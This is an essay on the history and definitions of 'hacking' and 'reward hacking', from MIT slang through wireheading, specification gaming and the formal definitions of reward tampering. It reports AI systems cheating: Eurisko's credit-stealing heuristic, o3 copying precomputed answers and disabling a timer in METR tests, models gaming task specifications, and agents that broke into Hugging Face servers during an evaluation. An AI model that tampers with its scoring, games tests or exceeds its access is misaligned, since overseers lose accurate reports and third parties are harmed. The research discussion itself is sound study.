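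The club compiled a dictionary of its slang in 1959. O'Toole (2010) copied the entries from an online version into a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, *hacker (antedating Tech Model Railroad Club of MIT)*, and advised checking them against the paper original. A hack was "something done without constructive end" or a project undertaken on "bad self-advice", and a hacker was someone who made hacks. In a note that O'Toole thought was added later, an annotator says the term meant an unorthodox use of technology, usually one that engineers disapproved of, and implied neither malice nor kindness. The annotator adds that a hacker "avoids the standard solution", which could also describe Eurisko's lifeboat.

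It is less certain when students began to call their pranks hacks. Thomas Madden, who graduated in 1959, wrote in an online post that the word covered technical pranks such as welding a stopped trolley car to its tracks, but he later told Slice of MIT that he didn't remember people calling pranks hacks in his day.

The word took on the sense of intrusion soon afterwards. On 20 November 1963 MIT's student newspaper, *The Tech*, reported that the institute had curtailed many telephone services because of "so-called hackers", who had tied up all the lines between Harvard and MIT and charged long-distance calls to a local radar installation. *Antedating of "Hacking" and "Hack"* (Shapiro, 2025) quotes the article's description of one method. The hackers connected a PDP-1, an early computer, to the telephone system and had it search the lines until it found a dial tone that meant an outside line.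 So one of the first computers described in print as a tool for "hacking" was trying one possibility after another until something worked, as an optimiser does. Unlike an optimiser, the students wanted the loophole and knew that the telephone administrator didn't want them to have it.

Fred Shapiro, a law librarian at Yale who edits a dictionary of quotations, used to argue from this article that the malicious sense of "hacker" was at least as old as the harmless one. In *The birth of the hacker*, he explains that he gave up that view when the 1959 dictionary came to light. He still thinks the malicious sense appeared very early. He heard it often as an MIT undergraduate in the early 1970s, when *The Tech* also mentioned the hacking of vending machines, fire alarms and elevators.

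*Earliest Clearcut Use of Computer "Hacker"* (Shapiro, 2016) dates the first explicit use of the word for people who hack with computers to 1969. By 1972 it had both a good and a bad meaning among programmers, and *Rolling Stone* printed one description of "hacker" as "a term of derision and also the ultimate compliment". The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, has kept both meanings. Its entry *hack* gives the original sense as a quick job that produces what is needed, "but not well", and another as an incredibly good piece of work that produces exactly what is needed. A companion entry, *The Meaning of 'Hack'*, describes hacking as "an appropriate application of ingenuity".

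Outside computer rooms, the criminal meaning became the usual one. The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s first examples of "hack" and "hacking" for unauthorised access to computers date from 1982 and 1983, though Shapiro thinks the 1963 article should count. Break-ins and arrests made the news in those years, and in the film *WarGames* (1983) a teenager dials into a military computer. Some programmers tried to reserve "cracker" for intruders, without much success. *Reading Phrack* (2017) is Lunceford's study of a magazine that hackers wrote for one another. Lunceford points out that the people who build programs may also enjoy breaking into them to see how they could be better.

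### Rats, counterfeit money and wireheading

In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in an area of rats' brains involved in reward, and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. According to Yampolskiy's 2014 paper *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, the rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to get to it, lost interest in food, water and sex, and died early. Science-fiction writers later imagined people who lived like this, with a wire in the brain, and called them wireheads.

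Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses "wireheading" for any case in which an agent triggers its reward system directly instead of doing what the reward was for. He takes this looser use of the word from a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Yampolskiy compares wireheading to counterfeiting, because money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, and a counterfeiter gets it without producing either. His other human examples include companies that pay for favourable reviews, students who copy answers, and people who use birth control, which separates sex from the reproduction that evolution "rewarded".

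The examples are rather different. A student who breaks into the school's computer to change a grade alters the record itself, while one who copies from a neighbour deceives the teacher who fills it in. A couple using contraception don't share the goal that the reward evolved to serve, but they deceive nobody and tamper with nothing. So "wireheading" was already a broad term before 2016, and some of what it covered would later be called reward hacking.

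Yampolskiy thought examples in machines were very rare, and both of his came from Eurisko. One was H59, the heuristic that falsely put its name on other heuristics' discoveries without changing the rules of judgement. He quotes Omohundro's description of it as a "parasite" rule. The other is Lenat's recollection of coming in after an overnight run to find the program "dead". Eurisko had changed its own rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, which let it score well by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

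Weimer had already given a machine example in a talk a year before Yampolskiy's article came out, in which a candidate repair deleted the file of correct answers that the test compared its output with. But the talk was about program repair, and the people who wrote about wireheading were mostly interested in machines that didn't exist yet. Yampolskiy warns of a machine that kills people to protect its reward and one that turns the matter of the universe into memory for storing an ever larger score. He also describes a more modest failure, in which a system finds a simple action that brings an immediate reward and repeats it endlessly, like the automated scripts that collect points in online games. OpenAI's boat did something close to this in CoastRunners two years later.

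Theorists were meanwhile asking which kinds of agent would wirehead. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent change what it observes. According to Yampolskiy, they concluded that a reinforcement-learning agent would certainly use the box, because its reward is part of what it observes. An agent whose only aim was to preserve its original code would not modify itself.

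The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014), who wrote of organisms that "fake their reward signals", doubted that wireheading would be common. He argued that simple learners are too limited to know how to do it and can only stumble into it, like a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb. Sophisticated agents would know how but would have no reason to, because they would judge plans by their present goals, and rewriting those goals would leave them unfulfilled. Only an agent that judged plans by the score it would report afterwards would have a reason to tamper. He admitted that this was speculative and that he had heard of actual AI systems that had wireheaded themselves.

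In May 2016, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, stated the problem mathematically. One of their examples is a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A judge looks at the board and issues the true result, which they call the inner reward. The program sees only an observed reward:

observed reward = d(inner reward)

The function d depends on the state of the world. Normally it leaves the number unchanged, but if the program has altered its sensor to always report a win, d returns 1 whatever the judge decided. Everitt and Hutter call this self-delusion.

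A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the action a with the highest value

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

Here B(s | a) is the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, B(r | s) is its probability of then observing reward r, and the sum runs over all states and rewards. Suppose the program assigns a 60 per cent probability to winning a game and 40 per cent to losing. Honest play is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it assigns a 90 per cent probability to tampering with the sensor successfully, and failure brings a reward of −1, tampering is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the program tampers.

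An agent that scored the board rather than the report about it would gain nothing by this. But somebody would have to specify the value of every state, which is easy enough for won and lost chess games but not for a goal like making people happy. Everitt and Hutter therefore proposed an agent that uses the rewards to learn what its designers value. It has a second set of beliefs, C, about what the reward in each state ought to be, and may take an action only if B and C agree on every state the action could lead to. If the agent has no idea which positions are wins, C gives a reward of 1 a probability of one half. In a state with a doctored sensor, B gives that reward a probability close to 1. Because B and C disagree, the agent may not doctor the sensor, even though nobody explicitly forbade it. Everitt and Hutter left open how to specify C reliably.

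Everitt and Hutter assumed that a moderately intelligent chess program would just try to win, and that only a sufficiently intelligent one would think of tampering with its sensors. This is right for programs that plan. H59 and the candidate that deleted the answers didn't plan, but they had access to the source of their scores, and selection favored them because they scored well.

### June 2016

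The earliest known text that contains the phrase "reward hacking" is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from June 2016. This is only weak evidence about who coined it, because Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and their four co-authors, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, don't present the phrase as new. It may have been laboratory slang before it appeared in print. A month earlier, Everitt and Hutter described agents "subverting" their reward. The closest earlier wording is probably Yampolskiy's warning that a superintelligent system would be likely to "hack any security mechanisms" that kept it away from its reward function, but there "hack" has its ordinary criminal sense of breaking through security.

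Amodei and colleagues wanted to move the discussion of AI accidents away from superintelligence and towards problems that people could already experiment on. They listed five, two of which come from giving a system the wrong objective. One is negative side effects, as when a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase on the way, because its objective ignores the damage. The other is reward hacking, in which the objective has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They called this "a generalization of the wireheading problem".

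Amodei and colleagues use the running example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If its reward depends on not seeing any mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. Their buffer overflow example comes from computer security, and the agent in it exploits the same kind of bug as the Internet worm did. But the agent has none of the other traits that the word "hacker" suggests, because they write that, to the agent, the overflow is "a valid strategy like any other".

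"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" never defines "hack". It describes objective functions that solutions can "game" and puts "reward hacks" in quotation marks. It also says the chance that a "viable hack" exists should grow with the complexity of the system, just as the chance of bugs does. Both the older programmers' sense of the word and the criminal sense fit, which probably helped the phrase catch on.

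The paper gives six ways reward hacking can arise. It uses none of the earlier cases in the right-hand column of the table, which were matched to the six ways afterward.

| Cause | Example in the paper | An earlier case that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | A robot that closes its eyes sees no mess | GenProg's empty list, since the tests looked only at the order of the output |
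| Complicated systems | An agent could in principle run its own code from inside Super Mario | Robots in NERO that climbed walls through a bug in the game engine |
| Abstract rewards | A neural network that computes the reward is wildly wrong on some inputs | Murphy's Tetris player, whose score another program had derived from a recording |
| Goodhart's law | A robot whose reward depends on the bleach it uses pours bleach down the drain | Schoenauer's rock layouts, which scored well on a standard criterion |
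| Feedback loops | A system shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular | H59, whose high rating would have given it more chances to run |
| Environmental embedding | A game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that counts the score | The deleted file of correct answers |

Murphy's program fits the abstract rewards cause only loosely. It combined numbers from the console's memory and had no neural network, but Murphy hadn't chosen those numbers himself, and some turned out to be timers. The other causes fit fairly well, which supports Amodei and colleagues' claim that the same few causes recur in very different systems.

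They needed that claim to answer the objection that these failures have little in common, and that each shows only that a particular designer chose a bad objective and should choose a better one. Amodei and colleagues reply that general causes, such as imperfect observation, make it hard for anyone to choose well, so machine-learning researchers should study those causes. A shared name helps this argument because Feldt, who fixed his simulator, and Krcah, who changed his score, had little reason to think they were working on the same problem.

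Some of the proposed remedies come from computer security, such as isolating the agent from its reward signal in a sandbox (a closed-off environment where a program can do no harm) or planting deliberate weaknesses as "trip wires" and stopping any agent that uses one. Others are specific to learning systems. Designers could cap the reward, which would stop strategies that rarely succeed but earn a very large reward when they do. A cap would not stop a robot that closes its eyes, and it would not have helped with GenProg, whose bad patches scored the same as good ones. Designers could also prevent the agent from learning how its reward is produced. Ofria had tried something similar by randomising his test inputs, but his organisms found a way round it.

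Amodei and colleagues also applied the new name to older work. They described Ring and Orseau's delusion box as a demonstration of "reward hacking in a model environment". From evolutionary computation they cited the general observation that genetic algorithms often produce "unexpected but formally correct solutions", and one specific case, Bird and Layzell's radio. Their discussion of reward hacking does not mention Eurisko, Sims's creatures or GenProg. They wrote that there was less earlier work on wrong objectives than on the other problems, but in program repair alone, two groups had published careful measurements of the problem the year before, under the names of "plausible" patches and "overfitting".

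### Rival names

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed the term "perverse instantiation" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for cases where a superintelligence satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its programmers never meant. A superintelligence told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, a form of wireheading. The term suited thought experiments about immensely capable machines, but it never became common for programs that exploited loopholes in video games.

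*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which tests learning agents in tiny worlds made of squares, uses the term "reward gaming" and cites OpenAI's post about the CoastRunners boat as its source for the problem. It examines how to build agents that don't "introduce or exploit errors in the reward function". In each world, the agent learns from a visible reward, and some worlds also have a hidden measure of how well it does what the designers wanted. Two standard learning methods did well on the visible reward but failed on the hidden measure. The paper calls these failures expected because the methods have no built-in mechanism for handling such problems.

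Everitt, Hutter and three colleagues wrote about "corrupted" rewards the same year. The term describes the signal and, like "overfitting" in program repair, leaves out the agent's conduct. It covers both a faulty sensor that nobody has touched and one that the agent has altered.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) attempts to put these names in order. It uses "reward hacking" for the whole problem, which it defines as getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. It divides the problem into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, as the boat did. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, as H59 did. A footnote adds that others had called the whole problem reward corruption.

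The division is clear in principle, but one of the paper's own examples is hard to place. In 2014 a player showed that a precise series of moves in Super Mario World makes the console run code of the player's choosing. An agent could theoretically use this to give itself a higher score, which would be tampering even though the agent had only pressed the game's buttons. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also points out a harder problem, separating loopholes from creative solutions that people welcome. Its example is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and commentators at first took for a mistake. Hodjat's team had faced the same problem with its multiplexer programs.

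In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of cases on her blog called *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She had collected them from earlier lists and invited readers to send more. It became the standard catalogue in AI safety, a role similar to the one that Lehman, Clune and Misevic's collection, posted the month before, played in digital evolution. Another collection, on a discussion forum, has a title without a technical term, *Examples of AI's behaving badly*.

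In a DeepMind post of April 2020, *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity*, Krakovna and her colleagues defined specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it with a student who copies another student's homework to get the right answers. Because the term doesn't mention reward, it also fits GenProg's test suites and Feldt's penalties. The post's best-known example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. Part of its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside. The arm turned the brick upside down, which raised its underside, instead of stacking it. Krcah's jumping creatures had done much the same thing years earlier, when they toppled over to swing their lowest block into the air.

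The post also includes two judgements that earlier researchers had made separately. Such behaviour is a good sign to someone developing learning algorithms, because it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to reach a goal. But to someone who wants the robot to stack bricks, the same ability has produced a failure.

The phenomenon still has more than one name. Researchers in evolutionary computation could have claimed it as their own, but *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) uses all five problems from Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper, including reward hacking, as a framework for the field. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises the 2016 paper but calls the problem "reward gaming", where the paper itself uses "reward hacking". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) offers a formal definition of "reward hacking" in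 the first sentence of its summary, and some versions of the paper have "Reward Hacking" in the title. Since language models arrived, "reward hacking" has also gained another use. According to *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, people now apply it both to a system that learned undesired behaviour because training rewarded that behaviour and to a model that cheats on a task in its instructions, whatever it learned in training.

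### Back to computer security

Journalists discovered the subject in 2018, when the Q\*bert bug, Lehman and colleagues' collection and Krakovna's list all appeared within a few months. They mostly described it as cheating, and *Wired*'s article about the list was headlined *When Bots Teach Themselves to Cheat*. The coverage made the cases widely known but did little to connect them with people who break into computers, so a reader who came across "reward hacking" would have had to make that connection from the word itself.

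Bruce Schneier, who writes on computer security, defines a hack in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) as a clever, unintended exploitation of a system, one that the system's rules allow but its designers did not anticipate. This definition is not specific to computers, so accountants hack the tax code when they find a loophole in it, and Lenat's lifeboat was a hack of the Traveller rules. Schneier treats reward hacking as another instance, and expects AI systems to find hacks in tax law, financial markets and other systems of rules far faster than people do.

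Schneier distinguishes systems that people deliberately set to look for weaknesses, like the machines in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, from systems that hack by accident because nobody told them what not to do. To illustrate the accidental kind, he starts from the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company's engineers had written engine software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. He suggests that an AI system asked to design software that performed well and passed the test might arrive at the same trick without anyone intending fraud. His example is hypothetical, but Ofria's organisms had already evolved to behave differently under test.

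Schneier's definition is so broad that it covers nearly every exploit in this history, and it ignores whether the exploiter understood what it was doing, which matters to the law and to most people. The students in 1963 knew whose telephone lines they were using, but a search program can find a loophole in a tax code without any understanding of taxes.

An incident in July 2026 was hacking both in the criminal sense that newspapers used in the 1980s and in the 2016 sense of reward hacking. OpenAI agents taking a test of their ability to find security holes broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

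### Old cases under the new name

Reinforcement learning had its own unnamed cases. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around its starting point. On each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back, so it could keep collecting reward by circling. Large circles are also very stable on a bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm concluded that designers must choose reward functions "with great care". In 2004 another group rewarded a small Lego robot for staying on a marked path, and it learned to zigzag backwards over the first, straight stretch instead of following the bends.

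Lists of reward hacking examples now include both, along with Eurisko. Eurisko's H59 has been described under more names, over a longer period, than any other case.

| Year | Who | What they called H59's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Lenat | A bug, and "finessing" the evaluation |
| 1984 | Johnson | Cheating |
| 2008 | Omohundro | A parasite |
| 2014 | Yampolskiy | Wireheading |
| From 2018 | Krakovna's list | Specification gaming |
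| Today | Reference works | Reward hacking |

Each name came from what the writer was working on. Lenat had a program to repair, Johnson was writing for a general audience, and Omohundro and Yampolskiy were looking for precedents for machines that might rewrite their own goals. Krakovna wanted a catalogue, so she needed a name that would cover examples involving a war game, a brick and a boat. The accounts of H59 changed very little, except that in Omohundro's version the rule did nothing but insert its own name.

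Relabelling a result as a reward hack can change how it is judged. Bird and Layzell published their radio as a success, but listing it among the reward hacks in a reference work makes it a failure. Eurisko's fleets did exactly what Lenat, who ran the program, wanted. Including them silently changes the standard from his intentions to those of the people who wrote the rules.

The new name has also made the old cases easier to find. In his 1983 paper, Lenat complains about a bug and never uses the phrase "reward hacking". Searching for that phrase would once have turned up almost nothing from before 2016, but today it leads to the lists, and through them to Lenat's paper.

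## Which of the old cases count as hacking under later definitions

Reference works now list Eurisko's fleets, the evolved radio and the circling boat together as reward hacking. Since 2018, researchers have proposed sharper definitions that classify these cases differently. The classification depends on whether two scores rank the same behaviour differently, whether the program altered the scoring, and whether it had ever trained on the score.

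### Two rewards that rank policies differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they call the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions, a true one that expresses what the designer wants and a proxy that the program actually receives. Each function gives every policy a value J, the total reward that the policy earns on average. The two functions are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

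J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the reward under one function while lowering it under the other. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

Take a boat race with invented numbers. The true reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, and the proxy is the game's points.

| Policy | True reward | Points |
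|---|---|---|
| Finish the race | 1 | 800 |
| Circle for points | 0 | 1,200 |

Switching from finishing to circling raises the points by 400 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0, so the two functions are hackable.

Now suppose the designer replaces the points with a reward for progress along the course, and the boat can also stay at the start.

| Policy | True reward | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|
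| Finish the race | 1 | 10 |
| Circle for points | 0 | 1 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 |

Switching between any two of these three policies never raises one reward while lowering the other, so the two reward functions are unhackable over this set. The proxy still differs from the true reward, because it gives a higher reward to circling than to staying put.

This safety disappears once the boat may act at random. A policy that finishes in 5 per cent of races and otherwise stays at the start has an average true reward of 0.05 and an average progress reward of 0.5. Circling has a true reward of 0 and a progress reward of 1. A boat that switches from the random policy to circling therefore gains progress reward but loses its small chance of finishing.

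The main result of Skalse and colleagues is that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, any pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof is simplest if policies can pick a plan at random and then stick to it. If the two functions are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two policies can give any reward between theirs, so for any third policy, one mixture has the same true reward and one has the same proxy reward. If these mixtures differ, the one halfway between them scores higher than the third policy on one measure and lower on the other. For circling, the mixture with the same true reward finishes 0 per cent of races and the one with the same progress reward finishes 10 per cent, so the halfway mixture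 is the 5 per cent policy. The functions can therefore be unhackable only if the two mixtures are the same for every policy, and then the functions rank all policies in the same order.

A policy that depends only on the current situation can't stick to a plan in this way, so Skalse and colleagues prove that case differently. Their theorem covers any set of policies with some "volume", meaning roughly that the probability of every action can be adjusted a little in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic policies both have this property. A designer therefore can't avoid the result by assuming that training will find only good policies.

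Skalse and colleagues claimed that any finite set with at least two really different policies allows a non-constant proxy that is unhackable and yet ranks the policies differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim, which fails for a set of only two. In the two-policy race, the true reward favours finishing. A proxy must either rank the policies the same way, favour circling, which makes the pair hackable, or rate the two equally, which makes it constant. The harmless difference in the progress example was possible only because that example had a third policy.

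Reasonable simplifications can fail even on a short list of policies. In an example from the 2022 paper, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each room. That proxy is safe, but it would not be if the kitchen were worth 3, because it rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) more than cleaning the kitchen alone.

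### Applying it to the old cases

By this standard, almost every score in this history was hackable, including many that caused no trouble. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition also counts a proxy and a true reward as a hackable pair if some policy scores low on the proxy and high on the true reward, although a program trying to raise the proxy is unlikely to find such a policy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

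The definition describes a pair of reward functions, so to classify an actual case we must also ask whether the search moved to a candidate that scored higher but was worth less. In many of the old cases it plainly did. GenProg gave a program that always returns an empty list a higher score than a sorter that gets most lists right but fails one test, though the sorter is more useful. Sims's towers likewise scored higher than slow walkers but were worth less. Skalse and colleagues themselves give the CoastRunners boat and the evolved radio as examples.

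Whether Eurisko's fleets count as hacking depends on whose wishes define the true reward. There was a reversal if the true reward is what the game's designers wanted, but not if it is what Lenat wanted. The definition leaves that choice to whoever applies it, so two people can classify the same fleet differently while agreeing on all the facts.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues, which comes closer to ordinary usage. The definition uses a reference policy, such as the way people normally play the game, and applies only if the proxy and the true reward are correlated under that policy. Hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy reward has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the first invented race, circling is hacking if the reference boat usually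 finishes. In the second, nothing counts as hacking because the best policy under the progress reward is to finish, although Skalse's definition makes that pair of rewards hackable once random policies are allowed.

This version also explains why the correlation matters. Schoenauer's team trusted its geological criterion because it worked on the layouts that geologists normally consider. If it had failed on those too, it would have been a bad score, and few people would call the result a hack.

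### A sensible score in a faulty simulator

Both definitions assume that the two reward functions apply to the same world. This fits CoastRunners but not Feldt's case, where the penalties for a bad landing were sensible and the error was in the simulator that calculated the landings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore treats "model exploitation" separately, with one reward function and two versions of the world, one simulated and one real. The simulator is exploitable if some policy A does better than policy B in the simulator but worse than B in reality.

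Feldt's brake programs fit this definition exactly. In the simulator, a program that returned not-a-number scored higher than one that braked well on most landings, but on a real runway it would have done much worse. Cheney's vibrating robots also fit, as do Sims's twitching swimmers if ordinary physics counts as the reality they were supposed to obey.

The paper also shows mathematically that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking in the real world by constructing a suitable faulty reward. One could describe Feldt's simulator, for example, as a reward function that wrongly gave perfect marks to certain programs. But not every case of reward hacking can be rewritten as model exploitation, because some hackable rewards don't correspond to any error in a simulator.

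The aircraft brakes case can be called reward hacking, but the term obscures that the fault was in Feldt's simulator. He had to repair it, and a better penalty formula would not have helped.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about simulators than Skalse and colleagues reach about rewards. It finds that exploitation is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. Even for finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe simulator. As a remedy, the paper proposes ignoring small reversals, and it derives how far ahead a program can plan in an imperfect simulator before large reversals become possible.

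Hide-and-seek fits neither description well. Baker and colleagues rewarded the seekers for seeing the hiders, and box surfing let the seekers see them, so the reward went to the right team. The simulator also wasn't modeling a real game with boxes, so it did not misrepresent one. Box surfing counts as an exploit only if the simulator is compared with how the researchers expected boxes to move instead of with reality.

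### Gaming the reward or tampering with it

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) keeps the earlier distinction between reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in the reward, and reward tampering, which changes the process that computes it. A tampering agent changes its objective to fit the world as it is, rather than acting on the world to meet the objective as agents normally do.

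Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. At each step the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. If the programmer had typed a plus sign by mistake, an agent that pushed rocks into the goal area would be gaming. An agent that itself changed the minus sign to a plus would be tampering.

Everitt and Hutter split tampering further, according to what the agent changes:

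- the reward function, the program or rule that computes the reward
- the feedback that trains the reward function, for example if the agent manipulates the person giving it
- the input to the reward function, as when an agent glues a picture in front of its own camera

H59 counts as tampering because it wrote a false entry into the list used to award credit. This changed the input to the rule for awarding credit but not the rule itself. In its other self-inflicted failure, Eurisko tampered with the reward function itself by changing its rules of judgement until making no errors counted as much as making discoveries.

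The candidate repair that deleted the file of correct answers also tampered, and it seems best classed as tampering with the reward function. Although the comparison program stayed the same, which suggests tampering with the input, the deleted file defined what counted as correct. Once it was gone, any candidate that produced no output matched it. Everitt and Hutter's illustration of tampering is similar, since it involves changing an objective so that every answer counts as right.

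GenProg's patches to PHP are a borderline case. They broke the copy of PHP that ran the test script, which resembles tampering, but the harness counted the crash as a success because of a mistake in the harness.

No old case clearly involves tampering with feedback, because software computed nearly all the scores. Lenat did judge Eurisko's results by hand each morning, but he reports no heuristic that influenced his judgement.

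Most of the remaining cases are gaming. Sims's towers did not tamper with the formula for average speed, and the boat did not tamper with the game's counter. Ofria's organisms behaved differently during the test, but they did not change the test.

Skalse and colleagues find the division between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise", since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if its effects show up in the state of the world. Q\*bert is also hard to classify. If the theory posted on the Atari forum is right, the game wrote a snake's position over the timer that should have ended the level, so the policy changed the game's memory using only the joystick. A person could reasonably call that either gaming a buggy game or indirectly tampering with its memory.

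Everitt and Hutter offer a more exact test, based on a diagram of what causes what. An agent has an incentive to tamper with something if it lies on a causal path from the agent's actions to its reward, unless it affects the reward only by giving the agent useful information. Under this definition, an agent can have an incentive without having a plan. The list of discoverers lay on such a path for H59, because H59 could write to the list and H59's Worth depended on it. In Sims's system, no path led from a creature's joints to the formula that scored it.

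Lenat blocked the exploit by protecting a small layer of code. Everitt and Hutter expect such isolation to fail eventually against sufficiently capable agents, and look for designs that remove the incentive to tamper. That concern doesn't apply to H59, which couldn't search for a way around a barrier.

### Trained on a score, or told about a task

All these definitions assume that training or some other search has pushed the program towards a high score. Language models created a possible exception, because a model can cheat on a task that a person gives it in words even though its score on that task has never influenced its training.

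*Confusion around the term reward hacking* uses "task gaming" for cases where a model pursues a high score on a measure it knows about, such as a set of tests, in a way that violates the user's wishes. It uses "misspecified-reward exploitation" for the older kind of failure, in which training itself rewards an unwanted strategy. Identifying this older kind requires the trained model, the reward it trained on, and the reward the developers wanted.

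The first measurements that made this distinction pressing appear in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which describes tests of o3, a model that OpenAI had trained heavily by reinforcement learning. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the scoring code compared the program's answer with a correct one and measured the time taken. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the timer relied on, so it appeared to take almost no time.

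METR reports such behaviour in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The table in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* shows a far higher rate on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

| RE-Bench task | Runs | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a graphics-processor program | 24 | 6 |
| Build a system that solves programming-contest problems | 28 | 12 |
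| Speed up the training of a language model | 21 | 21 |
| All RE-Bench tasks counted | 128 | 39 |

METR suggests the difference may arise because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks were also harder. The figures are probably too low, because each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other found.

o3 received no reward for these scores. METR points this out in a footnote and follows the common usage anyway, on the view that the model learned to cheat during training on similar tasks and carried the habit over. The author of *Confusion around the term reward hacking* considers this plausible but not proven. A model might also have learned, from flawless rewards, never to give up, and that persistence might turn into cheating when a task is too hard.

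Some evidence shows that exploiting a flawed reward in training and cheating on a task can occur separately. Training a model only on correctly labelled answers can still increase cheating on tests, and so can training it on documents that describe reward hacking. A model can also learn to flatter because human raters or a learned reward favour it. It then exploits a flawed reward in training without cheating on any task it was set.

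Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested the link with training more directly. They built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, a model had to answer questions stored in separate files, one of which was empty, and was told that the scoring code checked only for an answer in the right format. Inventing an answer for the empty file counted as gaming, unless the model said in its answer that the task was missing. In another, the model played a customer service agent that had to send every customer a link to rate the agent. Gaming meant leaving out the link more often for an angry customer than for a friendly one.

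Every frontier model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models with published weights, in which the second model came from the first through further training that included reinforcement learning. The later model cheated more in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

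This strongly suggests that reinforcement learning makes task gaming more common, even on tasks unlike those used in training. It doesn't show that the training rewards were faulty. Part of the increase reflects ability, since the earlier models could not get far enough in some of the more complicated settings to cheat. Letting a model withdraw from a task, or telling it not to use a particular loophole, reduced the cheating considerably but didn't end it.

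All the old cases that count as hacking are misspecified-reward exploitation, if one extends the term from reinforcement learning to evolution and other kinds of search. In each case, someone ran a search to improve the score that was exploited. None is task gaming, because the programs could not understand instructions. In 1997, nobody could tell a neural network in words to play five-in-a-row fairly, and GenProg received tests and a faulty program, but no instructions it could have understood and ignored.

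### The cases against the definitions

The table applies the definitions to some of the old cases and two recent ones. The second column refers to what the search or model actually did, because almost any score is hackable in principle.

| Case | Higher score, lower true value? | Gaming or tampering | Misspecified reward or task gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko's fleets | Only by the game designers' aims | Gaming, by the same aims | Misspecified reward, by the same aims |
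| H59 | Yes | Tampering (input) | Misspecified reward |
| Sims's falling towers | Yes | Gaming | Misspecified reward |
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Yes, because the simulator was wrong | Gaming | Misspecified reward, in a broad sense |
| GenProg's empty list | Yes | Gaming | Misspecified reward |
| Deleted target files | Yes | Tampering (probably the reward function) | Misspecified reward |
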